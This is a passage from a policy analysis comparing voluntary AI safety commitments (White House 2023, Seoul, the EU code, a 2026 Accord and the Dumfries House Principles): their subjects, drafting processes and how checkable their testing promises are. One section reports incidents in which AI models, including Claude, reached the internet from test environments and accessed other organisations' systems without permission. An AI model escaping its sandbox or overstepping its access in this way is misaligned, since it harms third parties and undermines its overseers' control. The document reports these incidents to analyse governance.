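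"Responsible research" could also mean taking precautions while doing research, including research that makes models more capable. The 2023 White House commitments contain little about this apart from keeping unreleased weights secure, and concentrate on what a company does before it releases a model to the public. The Seoul commitments call for risk assessment before and during training "as appropriate", and the Accord's monitoring starts during training. A drafter who wants to prevent accidents inside the laboratory should mention them explicitly, because a promise of "responsible research" on its own will probably produce only a grant programme and some papers.

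### Who is accountable to whom

The documents differ even more on "accountability". The word does not appear in the 2023 White House commitments, which rely on published reports and leave readers to draw their own conclusions. The Hiroshima code links accountability to both public reports and internal company procedures, such as staff training.

In the Seoul text, accountability is mostly a matter of internal organisation. Companies assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and they keep their internal arrangements under review. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders are involved. Signatories to the EU code also assign responsibility for risk at each level of management, but they answer to a regulator as well. Under the Accord, staff and auditors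 report to a committee of the board. This is a real check on a chief executive who wants to ignore a problem, provided the committee is willing to use it, but it provides no reports to the public.

The Dumfries House Principles use the word in yet another sense. Under the detailed text, according to Thesis9, anyone affected by a high-stakes decision in an area such as health, justice or education should be able to appeal to a human if AI played a part. Suppose a hospital's model for ranking surgery patients wrongly puts someone near the bottom. The Seoul commitments would have the developer appoint someone to manage severe risks, which may not include this one. The Accord's auditor would look at controls against hacking and weapons. Only the Dumfries House text would help the patient, through an appeal that the hospital, not the developer, would have to provide.

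Press coverage has blurred the meaning further. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) paraphrases the principles as meaning that humans must always be in control of AI, but the heading on high stakes says only that humans stay accountable. A person can be accountable for a system that nobody controlled at the time, as a minister is for a department's mistakes, so companies that agree to "accountability" have not necessarily agreed to keep a human in the loop.

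### From bias to models that break into computers

Bias appears in three of the eight White House commitments of 2023, those on testing, public reporting and research. Models that copy themselves or control physical systems were also a concern, but they take up only two lines in a list of things to test for. The Seoul commitments narrowed the focus to severe risks a year later. The EU code's four mandatory risks do not include discrimination, though signatories have to consider it when they look for other risks. By September 2026, the Accord's controls covered hacking, biology, chemistry and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino's summary contains nothing about bias.

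Incidents at three signatories explain part of this change. In the months before the Accord, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which their models had reached beyond their test environments. The 2023 commitments treat testing as the main protection, so they would have done little to prevent incidents that happened during tests. The Accord's clause on unintended access fills this gap.

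Politics probably matters at least as much. The Biden administration wanted companies to deal with discrimination, and its list gives the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as an example of a shared standard. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from that framework. An American pledge signed under Trump was therefore unlikely to contain much on bias, however the models had behaved. The EU code, written by experts, already required signatories to address loss of control a year before most of these incidents came to light.

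The wider social subjects have moved to other texts. The New Delhi commitments deal with jobs and languages, and the Dumfries House Principles deal with work, education and the environment. But neither text has an outside body, like the Accord's auditor or the EU's AI Office, to check whether companies act on it.

### What is usually missing

Four subjects rarely get more than a phrase, though all of them cause public arguments about AI.

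On labour, the 2023 signatories agreed to support training that helps students and workers "prosper from the benefits of AI". The Dumfries House text expresses a similar hope about fulfilling work. Neither document addresses people whose jobs disappear, or the pay and conditions of the workers who label training data. The New Delhi promise to share usage information is useful because the information might show which occupations are changing before official statistics do, but governments would still have to decide how to respond and pay for it.

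The EU code covers copyright more fully than the other texts, with a whole chapter on the subject. The Hiroshima code encourages "appropriate safeguards" for copyright-protected content. The 2023 White House text mentions intellectual property only in a commitment that companies will treat their own model weights as valuable property, and it doesn't mention authors whose books were used to train the models. When xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code, it called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

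The 2023 White House list treats climate change as a problem AI can help solve and does not mention the electricity AI uses. The Hiroshima code refers once to environmental and climate impacts. Under the EU code, companies record a model's energy use in the documentation form, mainly for regulators. The Dumfries House text is the most direct. According to Thesis9, it warns that data centres may not be sustainable if they are built without community engagement or in ways that damage the environment. Even there, no company promises to limit its energy use or pay for the new power lines it needs.

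Compensation is the clearest gap, since no list commits a developer to pay people its models harm. The Dumfries House line about sharing burdens fairly comes closest, but it does not specify who would owe what to whom. Voluntary agreements can cover compensation. After the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967, tanker owners set up a voluntary scheme, TOVALOP, to reimburse governments for cleaning up oil spills. AI developers could agree to something similar for, say, the cost of repairing systems that their models break into during tests, where the victims would be easy to identify and the bills fairly small.

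### Do the omissions suit the signatories?

In June 2026, before the Accord, Alondra Nelson, the founder of a research institute, complained that the White House, OpenAI and Congress were converging on a "narrow vision of AI regulation" focused on national security and frontier safety. Her remarks, which puresource-news carried, were about regulation, but the complaint applies just as well to the pledges. A serious promise on copyright, energy, layoffs or compensation would quickly cost a developer money, in ways its shareholders would notice. By contrast, protecting model weights mostly serves the company's own interests, as does developing AI to detect cancer, which it would hope to sell.

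Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but raised a broader objection, telling the BBC that companies cannot carry on as though they alone decide what happens. The choice of subjects is a good example. If companies write the list, or can refuse to sign it, they can prevent any of their problems from being counted as a safety problem.

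Drafters can reasonably argue that a short list is easier to keep. Eleven broad actions let a company do the easy parts and describe the rest as work in progress. A board can read the Accord in two minutes and ask four questions about it. Adding subjects also adds parties to the negotiation, and one that includes film studios and electricity companies might never finish. Other bodies are already handling some of these subjects. Courts are hearing the copyright cases, and the European Commission has dealt with the labelling of AI-made content in a separate code. A company in a lawsuit over training data will also avoid any promise that the other side could quote as an admission.

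The defence of the Dumfries House principles is almost the opposite, that they can be broad because nobody expects an auditor to check them. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that they are meant as values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their choices. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praising them for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values. Without an audit, though, a company can welcome all ten principles and change nothing.

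Brevity explains why a list leaves things out, but not why it leaves out these things in particular. The 2023 White House commitments included beneficial uses, which the companies were already pursuing, but not compensation, and that choice is hard to defend as a way of keeping the list short. The Accord's omissions are easier to defend on those grounds, since it drops the promises about curing diseases too. But the critics seem to be right about its omission of public reporting, which the same companies (apart from xAI) accepted in 2023, and which takes little effort and is easy for outsiders to check.

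Their case is weaker on labour. One developer can test its own model for dangerous chemistry, but it can do little about unemployment caused by thousands of employers using many different models. Most people would want an elected government, rather than six chief executives, to handle that. The EU code suggests that companies will accept an awkward subject when a law backs it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed its copyright chapter, several while authors or publishers were suing them.

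A drafter who wants a short list could therefore add a paragraph naming the subjects it leaves out and where, if anywhere, each is being addressed. For copyright, that might be the courts or the EU code. For compensation, the drafter would have to write that it isn't being addressed anywhere, so the companies would at least see that gap before they signed.

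## Drafting and negotiating the text

Whoever writes the first draft of a shared commitment has an advantage over those who comment on it later. Commenters mostly argue about what the draft says, so a topic it leaves out can be dropped without anyone deciding to exclude it. Officials and company staff worked out the 2023 White House commitments together. Independent experts wrote the EU code, the head of one signatory drafted the Accord, and a foundation that hosts private discussions developed the Dumfries House Principles.

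### The White House commitments of 2023

The 2023 commitments took eleven weeks, from 4 May, when Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, to 21 July, when President Biden announced the finished text with seven companies. Meta was not at the May meeting. An official said at the time that the White House had focused on the companies then leading the field, especially in consumer products. By July, Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection had joined.

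Officials and companies negotiated the wording in private. OpenAI described the process as "coordinated by the White House", which could mean anything from writing the whole text to chairing the calls. The administration consulted twenty other governments about the commitments but did not ask the public for comments. Harris met civil rights, labour and consumer groups earlier in July to discuss the risks of AI in general, but by then there was probably little time left to change the text.

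Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected to what she called a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors". She argued that a wider public debate would have raised issues on which companies would never make voluntary promises, because those promises would affect how they make money.

The White House published no earlier draft, so outsiders can only guess who asked for which terms. The clause limiting some promises to models more powerful than any on the market looks like a request from a company lawyer, since it spared the signatories work on existing products. The promises on bias and privacy seem more likely to have come from the administration.

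No leading American developer publicly refused to sign. Apple signed a year later, and xAI, which Elon Musk had announced nine days before the launch, never joined.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act gave the European Commission's AI Office until 2 May 2025 to have a code ready. The office looked for people independent of the developers and appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs drafted the text in four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Nearly a thousand participants registered, including developers, publishers, campaign groups and researchers.

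Work began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants had about two weeks to comment on the first, four weeks on the second (over Christmas) and less than three on the third. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

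Developers had more access than other participants because they also met the chairs in separate workshops. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that everyone else had to post questions in an online tool and hope for enough votes. The AI Office had a reasonable case for the workshops, since only the developers knew whether a proposed test was feasible. But the same meetings gave developers a chance to argue against tests that were feasible but expensive.

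Governments and companies also lobbied from outside the process. The US government wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the code, and in early July the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The head of the French developer Mistral was among them, but Mistral still signed the code.

Because the drafts were public, anyone can trace how particular provisions changed. The copyright provisions, for example, clearly became weaker. The first draft called for developers to do "due diligence" on copyright before contracting to use another company's dataset. The third draft called for reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever collected the data had respected publishers' opt-outs. The final code dropped the requirement to check other companies' datasets, though developers must respect the opt-outs when they collect data from the web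 themselves.

The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third moved it to a list of additional risks for "potential consideration". Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. The final version requires signatories to consider such risks when deciding what to assess, but they may conclude that a full assessment is unnecessary. Publishing the draft allowed the members to protest, though their protest may not have caused the change.

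The chairs also added some provisions and kept others that companies disliked. The third draft introduced a standard documentation form, which made the transparency chapter easier to follow. The final code still requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The number of commitments fell from eighteen in the third draft to twelve in the final code, mostly because the chairs merged some of them.

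### Refusing, signing in part and signing with complaints

Meta refused to sign the code eight days after it appeared. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He had a point about some of the detail. The Act's articles require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but don't explicitly require outside evaluators, while the code usually does. His argument is weaker as a reason to reject all three chapters, because the Act itself requires a copyright policy and technical documentation.

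At the end of July, xAI announced that it would sign the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. It could do this because the drafters had let companies sign chapters separately. If the code had been all-or-nothing, xAI might well have rejected safety terms it was willing to accept in order to avoid copyright terms it disliked. The disadvantage of separable chapters is that companies can pick the ones they find least burdensome. Drafters can limit this by keeping the separable parts few and publishing who signed each one, as the Commission did.

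Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Signing with public reservations is more useful to outsiders than silently refusing, because the company accepts the duty and also reveals which parts it will probably try to change at the next revision. None of the large Chinese developers was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

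### The Accord

Six companies signed the Accord about a week after the idea for it arose. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at the state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Stan recounts that Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped win support for it among the guests.

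The story depends on anonymous sources. Semafor had three, and Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Two of Politico's sources also said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch. Officials therefore had some influence on the wording, but how much is unclear, and no earlier draft is public.

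Models had entered outside computer systems during tests over the summer, so the companies had an obvious reason to show that they were acting. They also had to write something the President would sign. Rugaber and colleagues report that earlier on the day of the lunch, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". A draft with licences or release conditions would have had little chance of being signed, whoever wrote it.

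It helped that one of the companies covered by the text drafted it, because Zuckerberg knew roughly what rivals would accept and could call them directly. But a company drafting its own obligations tends to include things it already does or can easily do. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already taking some of the Accord's measures in some form, or had promised them before. Still, the draft went beyond existing practices, since its requirement for an outside auditor and a board committee goes further than the 2023 White House text.

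Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start "that the whole industry could come to". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Agreement was limited even among the signatories. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the day he signed that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

### The Dumfries House Principles

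The Ditchley Foundation published the principles on 4 December 2026, 78 days after the King's meeting on 17 September. The Biden administration took the same number of days between Harris's meeting and the launch. Before the King's meeting, The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reported, citing Politico, that about thirty people would attend, including government ministers and Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI. At that point, the organisers had published no agenda or guest list.

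Ditchley developed the text with people from government, universities and charities as well as company staff, according to Constantin. At the launch, the King thanked them for their engagement despite "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The King did not say what they had disagreed about.

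The convener seems to have influenced the content as well as the guest list. Before the meeting, a royal official told Politico that the King would not offer his own views. At Dumfries House, however, he urged the guests to keep AI under human control and recommended his philosophy of "harmony" between society and nature (ABC News). D'Cruz (2026) writes in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, a statement for the King's own charity, that the published principles recognise the importance of "drawing on the wisdom of the natural world". None of the other three texts contains a similar idea, though the executives might have arrived at it without him.

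Reports differ on whether companies signed. LaCasse refers to "signatories" and to the "signing of the new principles", and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, citing the BBC. Other accounts describe the companies' involvement in weaker terms. The Reuters report in The Straits Times describes guidelines "developed with" the companies. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes their representatives as "on hand" when Ditchley published the text, and the King's charity thanks those who attended and contributed.

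The weaker version is almost certainly correct. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the talks, announced no signatures, and it would have had every reason to announce any it obtained. It also says the September meeting was to consider whether a set of principles could be "collectively championed", which is looser than signing.

Because of this difference, if Nvidia did something the principles discourage, a critic could say that people from Nvidia had helped write them, but not that Nvidia had broken its word. It is also harder to tell which companies stayed out. Ditchley names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, followed by "other major technology companies", which may or may not include Meta and xAI.

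### Speed, openness, detail and support

| | White House 2023 | EU code | Accord | Dumfries House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the pen | Officials and companies | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | Ditchley Foundation |
| Who else took part | 20 governments consulted | Nearly 1,000 registered participants | Executives who received the draft | Invited people from government, universities and charities |
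| Time taken | 11 weeks | More than 9 months | About a week | 11 weeks |
| Drafts published | None | 3 | None | None |
| Detail | 8 commitments | 12 commitments, each with specific measures | Under 400 words | 10 principles |
| Companies accepting at launch | 7 | 26, plus xAI for one chapter | 6 | None |

The Accord took somewhat longer to settle than it appears. The companies signed in September without deadlines and agreed on some only in December, so they spent more than nine weeks settling a point that most negotiators would have put in the first draft. Signing quickly still had some value, because it committed six companies publicly while the summer's incidents were fresh, and a company that has already signed may find it awkward to reject a reasonable deadline. But without deadlines, the companies could also have made no progress for months.

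Support is harder to rank than the bottom row suggests. In July 2023 nearly every American company then training frontier models agreed to the White House commitments. The EU code has the most signatories. Among the large American developers, only Meta did not sign it, and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. No company has signed the Dumfries House Principles, but the people who wrote them came from a wider range of backgrounds than those behind any other text except the EU code. That range may matter to a campaigner, but a government that wants a particular test done before a company's next release needs that company's signature.

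### Does open drafting make a text stronger?

Kak appears to have been right. The only one of the four texts that was drafted openly is by far the most specific. It has a copyright chapter because publishers and authors took part in the process and asked for one. The closed negotiations produced nothing close to it.

The comparison is unfair to the closed texts because the EU code was also written under a law. The AI Act already required developers to have a copyright policy, so the chairs would have had to write something about copyright even if no publisher had taken part. The Act also required the code to cover systemic risks and how to manage them. In addition, the chairs did not work for the companies concerned. If the Commission had asked the same thirteen people to draft the code in private under the same law, they would probably still have produced a longer and stricter text than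 the Accord.

The successive drafts are better evidence, because the same people wrote them under the same law. They give little support to the idea that public comment pushes a text in one direction. Despite protests from rights holders, the drafters weakened the check on bought datasets each time they changed it, and then removed it. They gave discrimination less weight, then restored some of it. Anyone can respond to a consultation, but a large developer can assign a team of lawyers to each draft, while a small charity may have only one person to read it in their spare time.

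The last stage was also less open than the earlier ones. The chairs published no fourth draft for comment, so the public could not object to the changes made between March and July, including the removal of the dataset check, until the code was final. Lobbyists who know that a process will end this way have a reason to save their effort for the final weeks.

Openness clearly produced a record. Anyone can look up whether the EU code used to be stricter on copyright. For the Accord, it is impossible to tell whether Zuckerberg's first version had deadlines that somebody removed, or whether an official asked for public reporting and was turned down. A record can help at the next revision, since people who want the dataset check restored already have wording that independent experts once thought reasonable.

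### Does openness drive companies away?

One argument for closed talks is that they make compromise easier. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) that bargaining in public encourages representatives to take uncompromising positions to show loyalty to the people they represent. An AI company has to impress investors, customers and staff, some of whom want opposite things. Its safety director might admit in private that the company can afford a test, but find that harder to say in a written comment edited by the company's lobbyists.

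Meta refused to sign the EU code but did sign texts that companies and governments had negotiated largely in private. This is weak evidence for the argument, because the code, unlike those texts, is backed by a law. Kaplan objected to the code's contents and legal effects, and he would have had the same objections if it had been written in secret.

xAI provides a cleaner test. The same chairs published all three chapters of the EU code in the same rounds of drafting, and xAI accepted one and rejected two. The openness of the process can't explain the difference. The copyright terms can, at least in part.

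Microsoft and Amazon don't fit the theory well, because the text they didn't sign was the privately drafted Accord. They may have had too little time to review it. A large company's lawyers, security staff and board may all want to read a promise before the chief executive makes it, which is hard when the draft circulates a few days before the lunch. They may also have been put off because a rival wrote it. Either problem would result from the way Zuckerberg drafted the Accord, and a longer, more open process might have avoided it.

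Canada's code for generative AI is a useful comparison because no AI law backed it. The government consulted on its main elements for several weeks in the summer of 2023 and launched the code that September. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, objected to having such a code at all and publicly refused to sign, saying that Canada needed more "builders" and no more referees. The code still attracted many signatories, but most were not frontier developers, so the case shows only that consultation need not deter companies with fairly little at stake.

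Public drafting may still deter some companies from entering negotiations at all, and those companies would not be counted as refusals. The Dumfries House talks, for example, might have attracted fewer executives if Ditchley had published each draft. But where companies did refuse, the content of the text and its legal consequences explain more than the openness of the drafting. The larger drawback of openness is probably delay, since the AI model that prompted a negotiation may be obsolete nine months later.

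### Standards for a fair process

Other industries have argued for decades about who should write voluntary rules. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter from more than forty campaign groups including Oxfam and Transparency International, sets out ten criteria for bodies that write standards for companies. It is mainly about climate, but several of the criteria apply to any shared text:

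- **Clear categories.** The drafters define who takes part and in what capacity, and separate the companies that the rules will cover from independent experts and the people affected.
- **Balanced representation.** No single interest dominates, and the industry does not choose the representatives of other groups.
- **Accessible engagement.** People with little money or staff have enough time and help to take part.
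- **Traceable input.** The drafters can show what happened to each group's comments, including why they rejected some.
- **Declared interests.** The people who decide disclose their ties to the companies.

Campaign groups wrote the list and would gain influence from it, but their demand for balance is fairly conventional. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies in the United States, also requires that no single interest dominate. For safety standards, this has traditionally meant that no category of member holds more than a third of the places on the body that approves the text.

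The Accord fails that test by a wide margin. The principal author, his main ally and every signatory except the President came from companies subject to the promises. Elected officials helped with the text and arguably represented the public, which partly answers the objection. This defence applies more strongly to the 2023 commitments, where the White House ran the negotiation. But a government has its own interests, including a quick announcement, and neither administration explained how it had weighed anyone else's views.

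Ditchley invited a wider range of people, and it may have achieved a good balance. Outsiders can't check this because Ditchley has published neither a full list of contributors nor what each group asked for. In their letter, the campaign groups ask for "clarity about who is at the table". Publishing a guest list would provide most of that without revealing what was discussed.

The EU code meets these criteria best but still falls short on some. Its drafters were independent, and the registered participants came from every group with an obvious interest. However, the developers had separate workshops, which gave them more influence. Participants had two weeks to read and answer the first draft, which was very little time for a small organisation. The chairs explained their main changes in general terms but did not reply to each comment, so a publisher can see that the dataset check was removed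 but not whose argument persuaded the chairs.

If a pledge affects only its signatories, there is a good argument that nobody else has a right to edit it. A company lawyer might make this argument about a promise by six companies, on the grounds that a pledge is not a standard. The argument weakens once others start to use the text as a measure of good conduct, as the Justice Department did when its memo on corporate AI cited the Accord.

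A convener could make drafting fairer without taking nine months or putting every conversation on the record. It could negotiate a first draft in private, publish it for three weeks with a list of the people who worked on it, and then publish the final text with a page of the main changes and the reasons for them. The page could leave out who asked for each change. The King has already admitted that his guests disagreed, and Ditchley could describe the disputes without attributing any position to a company. The Accord's signatories could also have spared three weeks, since they took three times as long to agree their first deadlines.

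## Wording a promise so that it can be checked

A convener with three weeks to spare could spend some of them making the promises easier to check. "We test our models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities" sounds serious, but nobody outside the company could ever show that it was false. A checkable promise answers six questions:

1. Who acts, including any outsider who does the work?
2. On which models?
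3. What do they do?
4. By when?
5. What evidence do they publish?
6. Who may judge whether the company kept the promise?

With the answers filled in, the same promise might read: "Before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, each company will give an evaluator that does not depend on it financially at least 20 working days to test whether the model helps people make pathogens. The company will publish the evaluator's report on the day of release, and the convener will announce each year which companies have done so." A journalist could check most of this in an afternoon, though the company would also have to publish the number of operations used in training.

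### Which releases a scope clause covers

In July 2023 the White House limited promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September it changed the comparison to the "most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

Both clauses contain the word "current", which could refer to the day the company signed or the day it releases a model. Suppose that at signing, a leading company's best model scores 100 on some measure of overall ability, the highest in the industry, and a smaller company's best scores 60. The two companies then make five releases in the order shown. The "fixed" columns compare each release with the models that existed at signing, and the "moving" columns compare it with those that exist on release day.

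| Release | July, fixed | July, moving | September, fixed | September, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller company's new best model, 80 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leader's new best model, 120 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leader's cheaper model, 110 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Smaller company's new best model, 105 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leader's new best model, 130, after a rival's 140 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
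| **Releases covered** | **4** | **1** | **5** | **4** |

If the threshold in the July clause moves as the industry advances, the clause applies only to the leading company. A company in second place could release a model almost as dangerous as the leader's without testing it. Cohere, which signed in September, released Command R+ in April 2024. The model was Cohere's best so far but not the industry's, so the September clause covered it and the July clause probably would not have.

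The fixed readings have the opposite problem, because they cover more models every year. Cheap models now outperform GPT-4, so a company would have to test products that nobody is worried about. But the moving readings leave out cheaper versions, which may be the ones most people use.

The September clause also has a gap that the July clause avoids. It compares a new model with the best one the company has *produced*, released or not. If the leader has a model scoring 150 that only its own staff use, the clause doesn't cover a model scoring 145 that it sells. Neither text defines "overall more powerful", so it is unclear whether a model would count if it were worse than its predecessor at most things but better at virology, which matters more for safety.

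Later drafters set other limits on which models a promise covers. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that "frontier AI" at Seoul meant general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company that draws level with the leader is covered. The EU code relies on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to update that threshold.

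### Outside testing in four texts

Every text in the next table contains a promise of outside testing or assessment. Each part of the promise scores 2 if an outsider could tell from the wording what the company has to do, 1 if the wording gives some guidance but leaves an important choice to the company, and 0 if the part is missing. The Accord's scores are for the text signed in September.

| Part | White House, July 2023 | Seoul | EU code | Accord |
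|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Which models | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| What they do | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| By when | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| What evidence they publish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who may judge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total out of 12** | **6** | **5** | **11** | **3** |

**Who acts.** All four texts call for independent outsiders, but only the EU code defines independence. Its evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through management, and they must have expertise in the risk they test for. The other three score 1 because under them a company could call almost any contractor independent.

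The EU code scores 2 for specifying which models it covers, because the law sets a numerical threshold and the code has written criteria for exceptions. The White House and Seoul texts also limit which models they cover, but companies can dispute whether a particular model falls within those limits. The Accord applies to "frontier models" but doesn't define them, judging by the long extracts in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

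The EU code requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. It also requires that they get adequate time, and gives 20 business days as suitable for most tests. The 2023 text lists the dangers to test for, but a company only has to be "drawing on" outside experts, which could mean one consultant for a day. The Seoul signatories repeated the promise of external red-teaming, but the UK and Republic of Korea governments wrote only that companies should "consider results" from outside evaluations "as appropriate" when assessing risk.

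The Accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. The auditor doesn't necessarily test any models.

A promise is easier to check if it sets a deadline. EU signatories must complete the full assessment before putting a model on the market. The 2023 promise applies to "all major public releases" but doesn't clearly require the outsiders to finish before release. The Seoul text calls for a risk assessment before deployment but sets no deadline for the outsiders' part in it. The Accord had no dates. The December deadline for hiring an auditor would raise its mark only to 1, because Stan found no deadline for the audit itself. By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-release testing at the Bletchley summit had yet to give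 the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Published evidence is the only part where the 2023 text does best, because its public reports have to include the results of adversarial testing. Under the EU code, signatories have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary". Seoul signatories publish how they carry out their commitments, but needn't include test results. The Accord doesn't commit its signatories to publishing any evidence.

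The AI Office judges whether EU signatories have kept their promises. Under the Accord, the board committee does this; it is independent of management but still part of the company. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump also talked of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but the Accord's text gives such a group no role. The White House and Seoul texts leave the judging to anyone who reads the companies' reports.

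The totals give the six parts equal weight, although they are not equally important. A promise that leaves out what the company will do would be worthless even if it scored 10 on the rest. Another marker could easily give Seoul the same score as the 2023 text. Only much more generous marking would bring the Accord's score near the EU code's, though a chapter with detailed appendices can be expected to be more specific than a text of fewer than 400 words.

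The code's exceptions are also easier to check than they look. To claim that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator, a company must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then justify going without one in its report to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes an early draft that called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". That wording is harder to check, even though it sounds stricter, because a company and its critics could disagree about what counts as "sufficient".

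Detailed wording also helps people with no official role check a promise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers against the code's clause on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. The clause gives examples, such as giving the model more computation or fine-tuning it, so an assessor can look for each one in a company's published reports. A specific promise can also be used to assess companies that never made it. The eight include Meta, which refused to sign the code, and three Chinese developers.

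### Wordings that empty a promise

Most escape clauses have an honest reason behind them. A drafter who understands the reason can often meet it with narrower words.

"As appropriate" is the most common qualifier. Some flexibility is reasonable because testing methods are immature, and the 2023 text rightly calls model evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry". A test designed for a chatbot may also be pointless for an image generator. But if the company alone decides what is appropriate, it can decide that no tests are. The EU code uses the word often and limits this discretion by defining "appropriate" in its glossary as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A short pledge could keep the phrase and require the company to publish its reasons whenever it skips a test.

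A company that says it will "aim to" do something promises only to try. In the December statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies firmly promised to hire an auditor but said only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January. The difference is reasonable, since management can sign a contract with an auditor but can't order independent directors to attend a meeting. The companies could still have promised to call the meeting by that date and to announce whether it took place.

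The same statement refers to monitoring models around "critical areas". The Accord mentions "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and "like" leaves the list open. Drafters leave such lists open because they can't predict the next danger. A minimum list, with a duty to consider other areas, would allow for new dangers and still let an auditor check the named areas.

Security is the best reason for withholding evidence. A full account of how a model helped with a nerve agent would tell readers how to make one, and the 2023 signatories promised to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only where that was "responsible". This exception is weak because the company decides what is too dangerous to publish. It could instead give the full results to a named outside body and publish a list of the tests whose results it withheld.

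The rules themselves can also be secret. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. Even if the framework's terms are precise, the public can't tell whether a company has met them.

In September 2023 the White House added that red-teaming should be consistent with "contractual obligations". Firms such as IBM and Salesforce work with their clients' data and couldn't promise outsiders access to it. However, a company writes many of its own contracts, so it could create an obligation that excuses it from the promise. Limiting the exception to contracts that protect customers' data would mostly prevent this.

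Some promises apply only after an event that may never happen. The 2023 promise to label AI-made images and sound covers systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed". Companies cannot apply a watermark before they have developed one, but without a deadline for developing it, a slow company does not have to label anything.

Conditions that depend on what rivals do are harder to fix. Under the European Commission code, a signatory has no duty to protect a model's weights if someone else has published the weights of a more capable model. This makes sense, because a thief could download the better model instead. But a rival's release can end the duty immediately, and the signatory has an incentive to judge its own model less capable. Drafters could require the signatory to notify the AI Office and submit its comparison of the two models before it removes any protection.

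### When a looser text is better

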